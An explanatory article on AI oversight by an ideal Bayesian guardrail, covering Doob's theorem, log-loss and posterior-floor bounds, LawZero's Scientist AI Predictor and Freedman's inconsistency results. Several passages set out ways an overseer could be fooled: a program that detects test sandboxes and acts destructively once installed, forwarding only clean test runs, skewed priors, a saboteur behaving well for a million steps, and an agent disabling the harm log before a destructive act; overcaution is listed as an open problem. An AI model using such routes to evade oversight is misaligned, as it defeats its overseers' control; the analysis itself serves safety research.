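# How an ideal Bayesian overseer could be misled: inconsistency, misspecification and prior sensitivity

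## What is an ideal Bayesian overseer, and how could one be attacked?

Bayesian inference is a method for revising probabilities in light of evidence. It starts with a list of possible explanations, gives each a probability, and then raises or lowers those probabilities according to how well each explanation predicted the evidence. Statisticians use it to estimate the effects of drugs, and many philosophers treat it as a model of rational belief. Some AI safety researchers have proposed using it to decide which actions of a powerful AI system are safe enough to allow.

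An *ideal Bayesian overseer* is an evaluator that uses only exact Bayesian updating from a stated starting point. It computes the probability that a proposed action leads to harm, and approves or refuses the action based on that probability. "Ideal" means that it has unlimited computing power. A real system could only approximate this, because no real machine could do the exact calculation over a rich enough set of explanations. But engineers would be aiming at the ideal, and exact Bayesian inference can go wrong in ways that more computing power does not fix.

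### One update, worked through

Suppose an AI agent asks permission to install a program on a hospital's server. The overseer believes the program is either destructive and will erase patient records, or ordinary and will do its stated job. Before any test, it assigns these theories probabilities of 1% and 99%, and it refuses anything with more than a 5% chance of harm. It runs the program once on an isolated copy of the server, and the program opens files outside its own folder. A destructive program would do that in 80% of runs, and an ordinary one would do it in 10%.

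Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis *h* after evidence *e*:

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e)

With these numbers, the probability that the program is destructive becomes 0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.008 / 0.107, or about 7.5%, so the overseer refuses. A second run would stay inside the folder 20% of the time with a destructive program and 90% of the time with an ordinary one. If it does stay inside, the probability falls to about 1.8% and the overseer approves.

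The two theories form the overseer's *hypothesis class*, the set of theories to which it initially gives nonzero probability. The starting probabilities are the *prior*, and the revised ones are the *posterior*. The *likelihood* of a theory is the probability of the observed evidence if that theory is true, here 0.8 or 0.1. Because Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior probability by its likelihood, a theory that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

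Two further quantities measure how fast evidence separates hypotheses. *Log loss* scores a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On the first test run the ordinary theory had given the outcome 10%, for a loss of 2.30 in natural logarithms, and the destructive theory had given it 80%, for a loss of 0.22. The gap of 2.08 is exactly how far that run moved the logarithm of the odds. *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average size of this gap when the data really come from one of the two distributions, *p*, and the other, *q*, is wrong:

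D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

If the program is destructive, the divergence is 0.8 × 2.08 − 0.2 × 1.50, or about 1.36 per run. The prior odds of 99 to 1 against are 4.6 on the same scale, so it takes three or four runs on average to bring the odds to even. A wrong theory whose predictions nearly match the truth has a divergence close to zero, so it can take a very large number of tests to rule out.

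This reasoning assumes that one of the two theories is true. Statisticians call this *realizability*, the assumption that the process generating the data is in the hypothesis class. Its failure is called *misspecification*. Neither theory describes a program that can detect the isolated copy, behaves there as an ordinary program would, and erases the records once someone installs it. Such a program will open outside files in about one test run in ten, which will raise the overseer's suspicion for a while. But over many runs, even with correct arithmetic, the overseer will approach certainty in the ordinary theory and approve the program. *Posterior consistency* means that the posterior concentrates around the truth as data accumulate. The overseer can't achieve it on the question of what the program will do once installed, however many tests it runs.

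### The Scientist AI Predictor

No one can build this overseer exactly. People define it this way mostly because its verdict then depends only on three things that they can write down: the prior, the hypothesis class and the data. A wish to please the user or a hidden goal could enter only through one of these. The definition also gives engineers a fixed target for training and theorists something to prove theorems about.

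The main current example comes from LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. His group's earlier proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), described a "Scientist AI" that would act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another system's action causes harm and rejecting the action if that probability exceeds a set threshold. The paper noted that a conditional probability is undefined when the premise of the question has a probability of effectively zero, and proposed that the guardrail reject such questions too.

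*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this design. It starts from a prior P₀ over causal models of the world, intended to be broad and to favor models with shorter descriptions. Conditioning P₀ on a dataset Dₙ of *n* observations gives the posterior Pₙ. A neural network, the Predictor Q, is then trained to match Pₙ, using an objective whose only minimum is Pₙ. The dataset separates facts, such as direct measurements and proven theorems, from records that somebody made a claim. If a company writes "Compound C is safe" in a brochure, the dataset records as fact only that the company wrote it, and the posterior assigns a probability to the compound being safe.

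To oversee the system, the guardrail uses the Predictor to compare the probability of a designated harm if the system releases an answer with its probability if the system gives no answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)) too far. In a toy case from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working, but it also gives a 30% chance of harm if the user learns this, so the guardrail withholds the 55% figure. If the chance of harm with no answer were 1%, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds by about 3.75.

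LawZero wants to use the same approach on other companies' systems. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), research director Iulian Serban described the Scientist AI as the ideal solution for monitoring frontier AI and blocking harmful actions. The scope of the formal guarantee therefore deserves close reading.

The guarantee concerns training. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. Their theorem says that at any step of training

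probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors to be found among randomly initialized ones with a similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The inequality itself is simple algebra. The case for safety lies in the argument that both factors are small: serious harm would take many false "safe" verdicts that fit together, and nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. By way of illustration, the paper imagines a chatbot that could harm its users only if the guardrail made 100 errors for each of 100 people. If each error had an independent chance of 1%, the whole pattern would have a probability of 10 to the power −20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, though, and the authors concede that neither factor is directly computable in practice.

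The definition of "dangerous" uses the probability of harm according to Pₙ, so if Pₙ gives a real hazard almost no weight, a Predictor that copies Pₙ perfectly counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues write that whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards is "a separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". They assume that deploying the exact posterior with the guardrail stays within the permitted risk. They add that passing the guardrail's test on each answer does not establish this, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large effect.

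They also leave out the possibility that someone engineered the prior or the data collection so that Pₙ itself steers toward harm. The argument requires both to be neutral. They believe that selecting records to produce a particular downstream effect would be difficult, and very unlikely to happen by accident. But the low chance of an accident is no protection against someone who selects records deliberately. Separating claims from facts helps against lies, because a planted falsehood counts only as evidence that somebody said it. It is less clear how this helps when every record is true and an adversary has chosen which ones to include.

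### The ideal and its approximation

Three probability distributions matter here: the true one, which Bengio and colleagues write as P*, the exact posterior Pₙ, and the trained network Q, which approximates Pₙ. Approximation errors can arise because the network is too small for the task, is overconfident on rare questions, or has developed hidden goals of its own in training. More computation, better training and wider safety margins all address these errors. Pₙ can also differ from P* because of the prior, the hypothesis class or the evidence. This is a failure of the ideal itself, so it would remain even with unlimited computing power.

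The discussion below covers only failures of the ideal overseer. These aren't necessarily the more likely failures in practice, since a flawed network may well fail long before flaws in its target matter. But they would remain even if everything else went right. According to an appendix to the Predictor paper, the deployed system inherits the safety of Pₙ given enough computation, so its safety then depends on whether Pₙ is adequate.

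An older proposal has the same structure but no neural network. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, set out to specify a goal for a powerful AI with mathematical precision. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for defining a goal through the process that would work it out, instead of listing what is good. In a compact version from Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the value of a possible world is how good a person would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. In the 2012 construction, the process starts from an emulation of a human in a hypothetical environment with access to vast resources, and the AI adopts whatever values the emulation finally settles on. Nobody would ever run this process, so the AI would have to reason about what the answer would be.

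This evaluator is only partly Bayesian. It tends to use Bayesian methods in the step that identifies the human. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, observed that mathematical definitions of a person often rely on simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces a given record. A prior that favors short programs plays the same role. He pointed out that the best short program might describe the whole universe rather than the person in particular, and that problems also arise if a far more powerful agent is simulating the person. An AI that reasoned flawlessly about such a definition would still inherit its faults. Christiano offered the 2012 proposal as the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he did not think it was an adequate solution to controlling AI.

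### What an adversary would have to control

In security engineering, a system's *attack surface* is the set of things an attacker can touch. An ideal Bayesian overseer has no buggy code to exploit and no tired reviewer to fool, so an attacker can target only the inputs to Bayes' rule and the world that the rule describes. The attacker could be the AI under oversight, an outsider, or an employee of the developer. Some theorems use an attacker only to represent the worst case.

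| Lever | Access it requires | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the true state of the world | Control over the thing under judgment, and some knowledge of the prior | Write a program of a kind that the prior makes very improbable |
| Lying outside the hypothesis class | Control over the thing under judgment, and knowledge of what the class omits | Write a program that recognizes test runs |
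| Perturbing the model | Ability to alter the likelihoods slightly, directly or through the people who set them | Adjust the probability that one theory gives to a rare test result |
| Choosing the prior | Ability to set the starting probabilities, or the language in which the overseer measures simplicity | Start the destructive theory at one in a billion |
| Acting from within a hypothesis | No access to code or data, but a theory that contains the adversary must hold enough weight | A theory in which some agent produces the test results in order to win approval |
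| Selecting the evidence | Control over which true records arrive | Forward only the clean test runs |

In the hospital example, if the overseer started with a one-in-a-billion prior probability of harm, a destructive program would need about thirteen test runs, on average, before that probability passed the 5% limit. Under the original 1% prior, a single suspicious run was enough. Evidence can therefore correct a bad prior in this simple case, but an attacker who needs only one approval may get it before the correction happens. Selecting evidence is easier still. Ten runs of a destructive program will typically include two clean ones. If an attacker forwards just those two, and the overseer treats them as all the runs there were, its probability of harm drops from 1% to 0.05%, even though every record it saw was genuine.

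The assumptions behind the Scientist AI Predictor correspond to several rows of the table. Bengio and colleagues require that the class contain at least one correct model of the world, and they support this by allowing models of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code. If this requirement holds, the class is not misspecified. Their prior must give every model in the class some probability, so an adversary cannot exploit a theory with zero probability, though it could still exploit one with very little. They also assume that the prior and the data are neutral, which rules out tampering with either. Some hypotheses are malign, meaning that they describe an agent producing the observations in order to influence the overseer. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a theory would appear in the Predictor's explanations and raise its estimates of harm.

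How realistic these assumptions are depends on who the adversary is. Only an insider, or an intruder with an insider's access, can change the prior or the likelihoods, and ordinary security measures apply. But an AI agent that submits its own plans for approval already controls what the overseer judges, and if it also writes the reports on its own tests, it controls part of the evidence.

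## What protects an ideal Bayesian from being misled?

Several theorems limit how far exact Bayesian updating can go wrong. An attack on an ideal overseer must either violate one of the theorems' conditions or do its damage within the limits they set. Most of these theorems are about prediction in general, but Bengio, Cohen and other researchers have recently used them to derive bounds on the probability of harm.

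### Doob's theorem

The mathematician Joseph Doob proved the first general result of this kind in 1949. Miller's *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) gives a full proof, since Doob's own was "hardly even a sketch".

Suppose that each possible state of the world, θ, determines a probability distribution over what the overseer might observe, and that no two states determine the same distribution (a condition called *identifiability*). Suppose also that the true θ is drawn at random from the overseer's prior, and that the observations are independent random draws from the distribution for that θ (*i.i.d.*, or "independent and identically distributed"). Then, with probability 1, the posterior concentrates around the true θ as the data accumulate.

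The proof starts from the fact that an ideal Bayesian can't expect its own probabilities to drift in a particular direction. In the hospital example, the first test result raised the overseer's probability of a destructive program from 1% to about 7.5%. The overseer had given that result a 10.7% chance. A clean run would have lowered the probability to about 0.22%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average out at exactly 1%. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a *martingale*. A martingale that stays between fixed limits, as a probability must, eventually converges. Here it converges to the right answer because, over an endless run of observations, the frequency of each outcome approaches its true probability, and by identifiability those probabilities determine θ.

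The theorem's weak point is that "with probability 1" means probability under the overseer's own prior. The theorem guarantees consistency for every true state outside some exceptional set, which has probability zero under the prior. An overseer that trusts its prior can therefore be sure that it will learn. But an adversary who chooses the true state doesn't draw it from the prior, and so can choose one from the exceptional set.

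*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates this with an extreme case. An agent is certain from the start that an unknown number is 0, so it will never learn any other value. Doob's theorem still holds, trivially, because all the other values have a combined prior probability of zero. Miller replies that this criticism is misplaced because a well-chosen prior can make the exceptions very rare. If a model has finitely many numerical parameters and the prior density is positive everywhere, the set of exceptions has zero volume. But he concedes that the theorem doesn't establish whether consistency holds at any particular point. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) makes the same criticism.

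Frequentist statisticians judge a method by how it performs for each fixed truth, without averaging over a prior. According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), Doob's result may be all that a Bayesian requires, but a frequentist demands strictly more. The frequentist standard is the right one for an overseer that faces an adversary.

The exceptions disappear if the hypothesis class is *countable*, meaning that its members can be put in a numbered list, and every member has a positive prior probability. No member can then belong to a set of probability zero, so the theorem covers each hypothesis individually. Uncountable classes lack this protection, but a class of computable theories is countable because all computer programs can be put in such a list.

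Even then, the theorem concerns only the limit of infinite data and requires i.i.d. observations. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example in which a Doob-type theorem fails because the observations are independent but don't all have the same distribution. An overseer watching an agent that learns and changes its behavior won't have i.i.d. data.

### A fixed budget of errors

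The next guarantee holds for every sequence of observations, including one that an adversary makes up.

An ideal Bayesian predicts with a *mixture*, the average of its hypotheses' predictions weighted by their probabilities. If hypothesis ν has prior weight w(ν), the mixture ξ gives a whole sequence of observations the probability

ξ(x₁…xₙ) = Σ w(ν) × ν(x₁…xₙ)

No term in this sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term. For a hypothesis ν with weight w, that means ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w × ν(x₁…xₙ). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

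−ln ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≤ −ln ν(x₁…xₙ) + ln(1/w)

The probability of a sequence is the product of the step-by-step predictions, so its negative logarithm is the total log loss. The overseer's total log loss is therefore at most ln(1/w) more than that of any hypothesis in its class, where w is that hypothesis's prior weight. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives this derivation in three lines.

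If a hypothesis predicts every observation perfectly but has a prior weight of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the overseer's total log loss can be at most ln(2¹⁰⁰), or about 69 *nats* (the unit of log loss in natural logarithms). Giving an event a probability of about 1 in 22,000 just before it happens adds 10 nats, so the overseer can make at most six errors this confident. After that, it has to predict nearly as well as the perfect hypothesis forever.

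The figure of six errors applies to a very short theory. A prior that favors short descriptions gives a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to a theory that takes 100 bits to write down, roughly a dozen typed characters. A theory whose shortest description takes up a megabyte would have a budget of about 5.5 million nats, enough for some 550,000 errors of the same size.

The bound also doesn't limit when the errors happen. Suppose the overseer has just two hypotheses about an agent. Under one, which has nearly all the prior weight, the agent is always harmless. Under the other, which has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it behaves perfectly for a million actions and then commits sabotage. The hypotheses make identical predictions for a million steps, so the posterior doesn't change. If the second one is true, the overseer gives the sabotage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ just before it happens, and that one mistake accounts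 for all the error the bound allows. From then on the overseer is certain of the truth. A single mistake like this would be tolerable in weather forecasting, but not in overseeing irreversible actions.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a more drawn-out version. Many hypotheses of similar weight almost agree with the truth, but one disagrees at the first step, another at the second, and so on. Each observation rules out one rival, so the posterior on the truth rises very slowly.

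If the data come from a hypothesis in the class, that hypothesis's prior weight w also limits how often the overseer's probabilities can be badly off. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that the expected total KL divergence between the true predictions and the overseer's is at most ln(1/w). The overseer's probability for some outcome is therefore wrong by more than ε on at most ln(1/w)/ε² steps in expectation. With w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 6,900 steps over an infinite future.

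An AI agent under oversight decides which actions to propose, and so which questions the overseer has to answer. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves that, for a finite class with equal prior weights, the limit on the overseer's total expected error holds even when an adversary chooses every question based on everything that has happened so far. The true hypothesis must still generate the answers, and the overseer must see each answer before the next question. The overseer doesn't see the answer if it refuses the action, or if harm occurs where nobody can observe it.

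Averaging over all the hypotheses also does much better than trusting the most probable one. Cohen and colleagues note that error bounds tend to grow with ln(1/w) for the average and with 1/w for the most probable hypothesis. For a weight w of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, ln(1/w) is about 69 and 1/w is about 10³⁰.

### A floor under the truth

Another argument shows that the true hypothesis can lose only a limited amount of weight if it is in the class and generates the data, which need not be i.i.d.

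*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a quantity W, which is 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true hypothesis. W is large when the overseer considers the true hypothesis very unlikely. If the program in the hospital example is in fact destructive, W starts at 1/0.01 = 100. A test run then has an 80% chance of touching outside files, which lowers W to 13.375, and a 20% chance of being clean, which raises W to 446.5. The expected value of W after one run is 0.8 × 13.375 + 0.2 × 446.5 = 100, the same as before the run.

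This is no accident of the numbers. Write p*(z) for the true probability of the next observation z, m(z) for the probability under the overseer's mixture, and P* for the current posterior on the truth. By Bayes' rule, observing z changes W from 1/P* to m(z) / (P* × p*(z)). The expected value of the new W is therefore

Σ p*(z) × m(z) / (P* × p*(z)) = (1/P*) × Σ m(z) ≤ 1/P*

where the sums run over the observations that are possible under the truth. The factor p*(z) cancels, and the mixture's probabilities for these observations add up to at most 1. So W never rises in expectation.

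*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, applies to any quantity that is never negative and never rises in expectation. The chance that such a quantity ever reaches λ times its starting value is at most 1/λ. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock. If the price never rises in expectation, the chance that it ever reaches twenty times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise an investor could expect to profit by buying the stock and waiting.

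If λ = 1/δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior on the truth never falls below δ times its prior. For example, if the truth has a prior of 0.001 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior always stays at or above 0.00005. The guarantee covers all times at once, so an adversary can't get round it by choosing when data collection stops. Unlike the log-loss bound, however, it depends on the data being an honest sample from the truth.

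The floor can't be much higher in general. In an example from the same paper, the first observation is a 1 with probability δ under the true theory and with certainty under a rival theory, and both theories predict fair coin flips after that. If the first observation is a 1, the posterior on the truth drops to roughly δ times its prior. It stays there because later observations can't distinguish the two theories.

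The floor keeps the true hypothesis's probability from vanishing, but it doesn't make the overseer act on that hypothesis. Suppose the true hypothesis has a probability of 0.005% and predicts that an action is certain to cause harm, while every other hypothesis predicts no harm. An overseer that averages over its hypotheses will put the probability of harm at 0.005% and approve the action.

### From the posterior to a bound on harm

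Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want an estimate that is at least as high as the true probability of harm, even though nobody knows which theory is true. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well, and one of whom is right. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the right member's. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so one must also decide how unlikely a theory can be and still be included.

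Doob's theorem implies that if the data are i.i.d., the class of distinct theories is countable and the true theory has a positive prior, then the true theory eventually becomes the most probable one and stays there. The overseer picks the cautious theory, which is the one with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Once the true theory is the most probable, the cautious theory's posterior is no larger than the truth's, but its product is at least as large, so it must predict at least as much harm. From then on, the cautious theory never underestimates the harm. The theorem guarantees that this point comes but not when, and the overseer can't tell whether it has passed.

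For data that aren't i.i.d., the bound on harm relies on the posterior floor, which applies from the first observation. The simplest version takes the largest product of posterior and predicted harm and divides it by δ times the truth's prior. With a prior of 0.001 and δ of 0.05, this multiplies the product by 20,000. The result will often exceed 1, which makes it useless as a bound on a probability.

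Their stronger version is a *cautious-maximum rule*. The overseer ranks its theories from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it kept. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the overseer always keeps the true theory, so it never underestimates the harm of any proposed action.

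Here is an invented case with four theories about one action:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm | Kept at α = 0.05? | Kept at α = 0.005? | Kept at α = 0.00005? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 9% | 2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.99% | 60% | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.01% | 100% | No | No | Yes |
| **Estimate of harm** | | | **2%** | **60%** | **100%** |

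Averaging over all four theories gives a 0.87% chance of harm. An overseer with a 5% limit would approve the action using either this average or the cautious rule with α at 0.05. It would refuse under the cautious rule with either of the smaller values of α. If the true theory had a prior of 0.001, a 95% guarantee would require α to be below 0.00005, so the decision would depend on theory D's estimate of harm, even though that theory has a posterior of 1 in 10,000.

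The rule comes from the paper by Cohen and colleagues, who used it to build a system that imitates a human. Their imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the human what to do. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true model, but nobody knows that weight in advance, and they say they can't offer general guidance on estimating it. If the true model has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². At that level, almost any model that the evidence hasn't flatly contradicted could stop the imitator from taking an action.

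They suggest that early training could help. After the imitator has watched the human for a while, its posterior can serve as a new prior, which may give the truth far more weight. This works when most of the wrong models make different predictions early on, but not against models that agree with the truth throughout training and diverge later, which is how the saboteur in the earlier example escapes notice.

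Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on how much a cautious agent asks for help, but the limit is very high. It applies to the sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking. With two possible actions, a prior of 0.001 and α of 0.00005, the limit is about 4 × 10¹⁷. They call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether it can be improved.

In a toy test, the imitator did far better than that. It imitated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, starting from about half a million possible models of the agent. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or on roughly 4% of the steps on which a client wanted a recommendation. Clients would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes, and none quit.

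### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested their harm bounds on a *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. There were ten options, or arms, each with ten features known to be present or absent. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones marked the features that counted towards the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of marked features it had, and each reward varied randomly around that average. The overseer started with equal probabilities on all 1,024 possible hidden lists and updated after every reward.

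If a payout exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. The setup was meant to resemble a business whose profits conflict with safety. An episode lasted up to 25 steps. The agent favored arms with higher expected rewards, but before each step a guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeded a set limit. If it blocked all ten arms, the episode ended.

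The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail. The results for the cautious-maximum rule depended heavily on α:

- With α close to 1, the guardrail kept few theories and rarely blocked anything. The agent died often. It also earned more, up to a point, but at a limit of 10% the early deaths began to reduce its reward.
- With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything. Deaths were rare and rewards were low, even when the limit was generous.
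- In between, it performed much like a guardrail that simply averages over the posterior. Sometimes it had more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse.

For comparison, the experiment included a guardrail that knew the true hidden list. It allowed almost no deaths when the limit was low, but many at a limit of 10%. Even a perfect estimate can't make a loose limit safe, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of dying. The guardrail based on the i.i.d. bound behaved like the cautious-maximum rule with a small α, although the data weren't i.i.d.

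Another experiment measured how often the cautious-maximum estimate was at least as high as the true risk when an agent chose arms at random with nothing to stop it. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But when the true risk was 50%, the estimate with a large α was usually too low. The high overall rate therefore came from less dangerous arms, whereas an overseer most needs accuracy on the dangerous ones.

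This test was favorable because the class was small and contained the truth, the prior was even, and every payout gave the overseer evidence about the danger. Yet the truth's prior was only 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee would have required α to be below about 0.00005. At that end of the range, the guardrail blocked nearly everything. With a larger α, the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious rule to ordinary averaging.

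The paper lists overcaution among its open problems. Some simple theories might fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. A mentor who demonstrates safe behavior might help by giving the overseer evidence against such theories.

### What the bounds need

The harm bounds require a countable class of theories and a positive prior on the true one. Bengio and colleagues aim to meet both conditions in the later Predictor design, which they build from a countable collection of statements. But the values of α show that a positive but very small prior can make the guarantee impractical.

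The overseer also needs evidence that bears on harm. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor's dataset to be informative, meaning that as it grows, it must come to contain all the information about the true causal model that the observable variables could ever provide. But some questions have no observable answer. Bengio and colleagues include people's intentions and beliefs in this category, and say that the best anyone can generally do is infer their probability.

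Harm can fall into this category. In the bandit paper, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe two theories that make the same predictions about everything except the meaning of the harm variable. Under the true theory, the variable is 1 when harm has occurred, while under the other it is 1 when somebody has recorded harm as having occurred. As long as the recording works, the data can't distinguish the two theories, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors no matter how much data arrives. Doob's theorem doesn't help here because the true theory isn't identifiable from the data.

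Suppose the true theory has a prior probability of 1% and the recording theory 99%. An agent proposes to disable the harm log and then do something destructive. Under the recording theory this is safe, because the log will record no harm. Even after a million accurate records, an overseer that averages over the two theories would put the probability of harm at about 1%, below its 5% limit, and approve the proposal.

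After the destructive act, the log stays clean, as the recording theory predicted. If the true theory had given a clean log a probability of 1% and the recording theory 99%, this one observation would multiply the odds favoring the recording theory over the true one by 99. The attack's success would therefore make the overseer more confident in the wrong theory.

The cautious-maximum rule offers some protection. With a small enough α, both theories very probably stay among those the overseer keeps until the recording first fails. If the true theory counts tampering with the log as harm, the overseer will refuse the first attempt. This protection lasts only until tampering first succeeds. After that, the records no longer come from the true theory, so the posterior floor no longer applies.

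## How can a Bayesian with infinitely many hypotheses miss the truth?

Doob's theorem covers every hypothesis that has a positive prior probability of its own, but many statistical models can't give the truth such a probability. If the unknown is an entire probability distribution, such as how often incidents of each severity occur, the candidates form a continuum, and all but countably many of them must have probability zero. Statisticians then ask for the weaker condition that the truth lie in the prior's *support*, which means that every neighborhood of the truth, however small, has positive prior probability. Here, two distributions are neighbors if they give each outcome nearly the same probability.

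The statistician David Freedman proved in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) that when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with a die, the posterior is consistent at exactly the truths in the prior's support. He also proved that being in the support is not enough when infinitely many outcomes are possible. For any wrong distribution, there is a prior that has the truth in its support but leads to a posterior that converges to that wrong distribution.

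### A prior that settles on the wrong distribution

Suppose each observation is the severity of an incident, graded 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. The true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4, so grade 1 has probability 1/4 and each later grade is three-quarters as likely as the one before. In an example from *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986), the prior has this distribution in its support, but the posterior converges with probability 1 to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. If grade 5 and above counts as harm, the true chance that an incident is harmful is about 32%. The overseer's estimate converges to 0.4%, even though the observed fraction of harmful incidents converges to the true value.

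A simplified prior of the same kind shows how this can happen. Half the prior probability goes to the wrong distribution, Q. The other half is spread over near-copies of the truth, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, where Pₘ is the true distribution with grade *m* made impossible and the other probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. The weight of Pₘ is proportional to 2 to the power −2ᵐ, so the weights are in the proportions 1/4, 1/16, 1/256, 1/65,536 and so on, each number the square of the one before.

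1. High grades are so rare that removing one changes almost nothing. The near-copies therefore approach the truth as *m* grows, and every neighborhood of the truth contains some of them. The truth is in the support.
2. Every grade turns up sooner or later. The first time grade *m* appears, the probability of Pₘ drops to zero for good.
3. Q allows every grade, so no observation can rule it out. It predicts badly, losing 2 ln 3, or about 2.2 nats, to the truth per observation on average.
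4. The surviving near-copies predict almost perfectly, but they are the ones with high values of *m*, and their prior weights are minute.

After 100 observations, there is about a 95% chance that grades 1 to 8 have all appeared. If they have, the best remaining near-copy started at least 350 nats behind Q, and Q has lost only about 220 nats. More data widens this gap. The lowest unseen grade grows like the logarithm of the number of observations *n*, and the corresponding near-copy's initial deficit grows roughly like *n* to the power 2.4, faster than Q's loss of 2.2*n*.

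Freedman's own construction is more elaborate. According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, it uses one sequence of distributions that approaches the truth and another that approaches the wrong answer. The data push the posterior further along both sequences, but the weights on the first shrink so fast that the posterior concentrates on the second. Freedman traced the problem to the tails. At any stage the data cover only finitely many outcomes, but the posterior assigns probabilities to every possible outcome, and the data never correct a strong enough prior bias about the unobserved ones.

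### Typical failure and almost-sure success

Some statisticians objected that one has to know the truth to build such a prior, so the example showed only that someone could arrange an unlucky coincidence. Freedman answered in 1965 with a theorem about all pairs of a true distribution and a prior when the data are positive integers. He proved that the pairs for which the posterior is consistent form a set of the *first category*, which topologists consider negligible. A first-category set is a union of countably many *nowhere dense* sets, and a set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region with none of the set's points.

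The proof starts from priors much like the simplified one above. Each is a prior on finitely many distributions. One of these, Q, gives every outcome positive probability, and each of the others gives at least one outcome zero probability. If the true distribution gives every outcome positive probability, every outcome eventually occurs, so finitely many observations eliminate all the distributions except Q. The posterior probability of Q is then exactly 1, even if Q is not the true distribution. Priors of this form lie arbitrarily close to any prior, and Freedman used this to extend the failure to all but a first-category set of pairs.

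This is consistent with Doob's theorem, which says that failures have probability zero under the prior, because the two results measure size differently. A set can be negligible by one measure and large by the other. For example, list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and put an interval around each, with lengths that add up to no more than a tenth. Repeat with a total of a hundredth, then a thousandth, and so on. The numbers covered every time have a total length of zero, but they are topologically typical, since the numbers left out form a first-category set. In the same way, the truths that a given prior fails to learn may have probability zero under that prior and still be topologically typical.

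An adversary has no reason to draw the truth from the prior or to choose a topologically typical one. It needs only one truth that it can produce and that the overseer won't learn. *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) shows that requiring computability doesn't rule out such failures. For any pair of a prior and a truth, there is another such pair arbitrarily close to it that a computer program can specify exactly and for which the posterior is inconsistent.

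They also show that, under mild conditions, the overseer learns every *Schnorr random* truth. A truth is Schnorr random if it passes every test in a certain class of computable statistical tests for being a typical draw from the prior. But deliberately programmed behavior is computable, and a computable truth is Schnorr random only if the prior gives it a positive probability of its own.

### Priors that people have proposed

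Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians tended to respond to the 1963 example with "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that." The two therefore looked for failures among priors that practicing statisticians had recommended.

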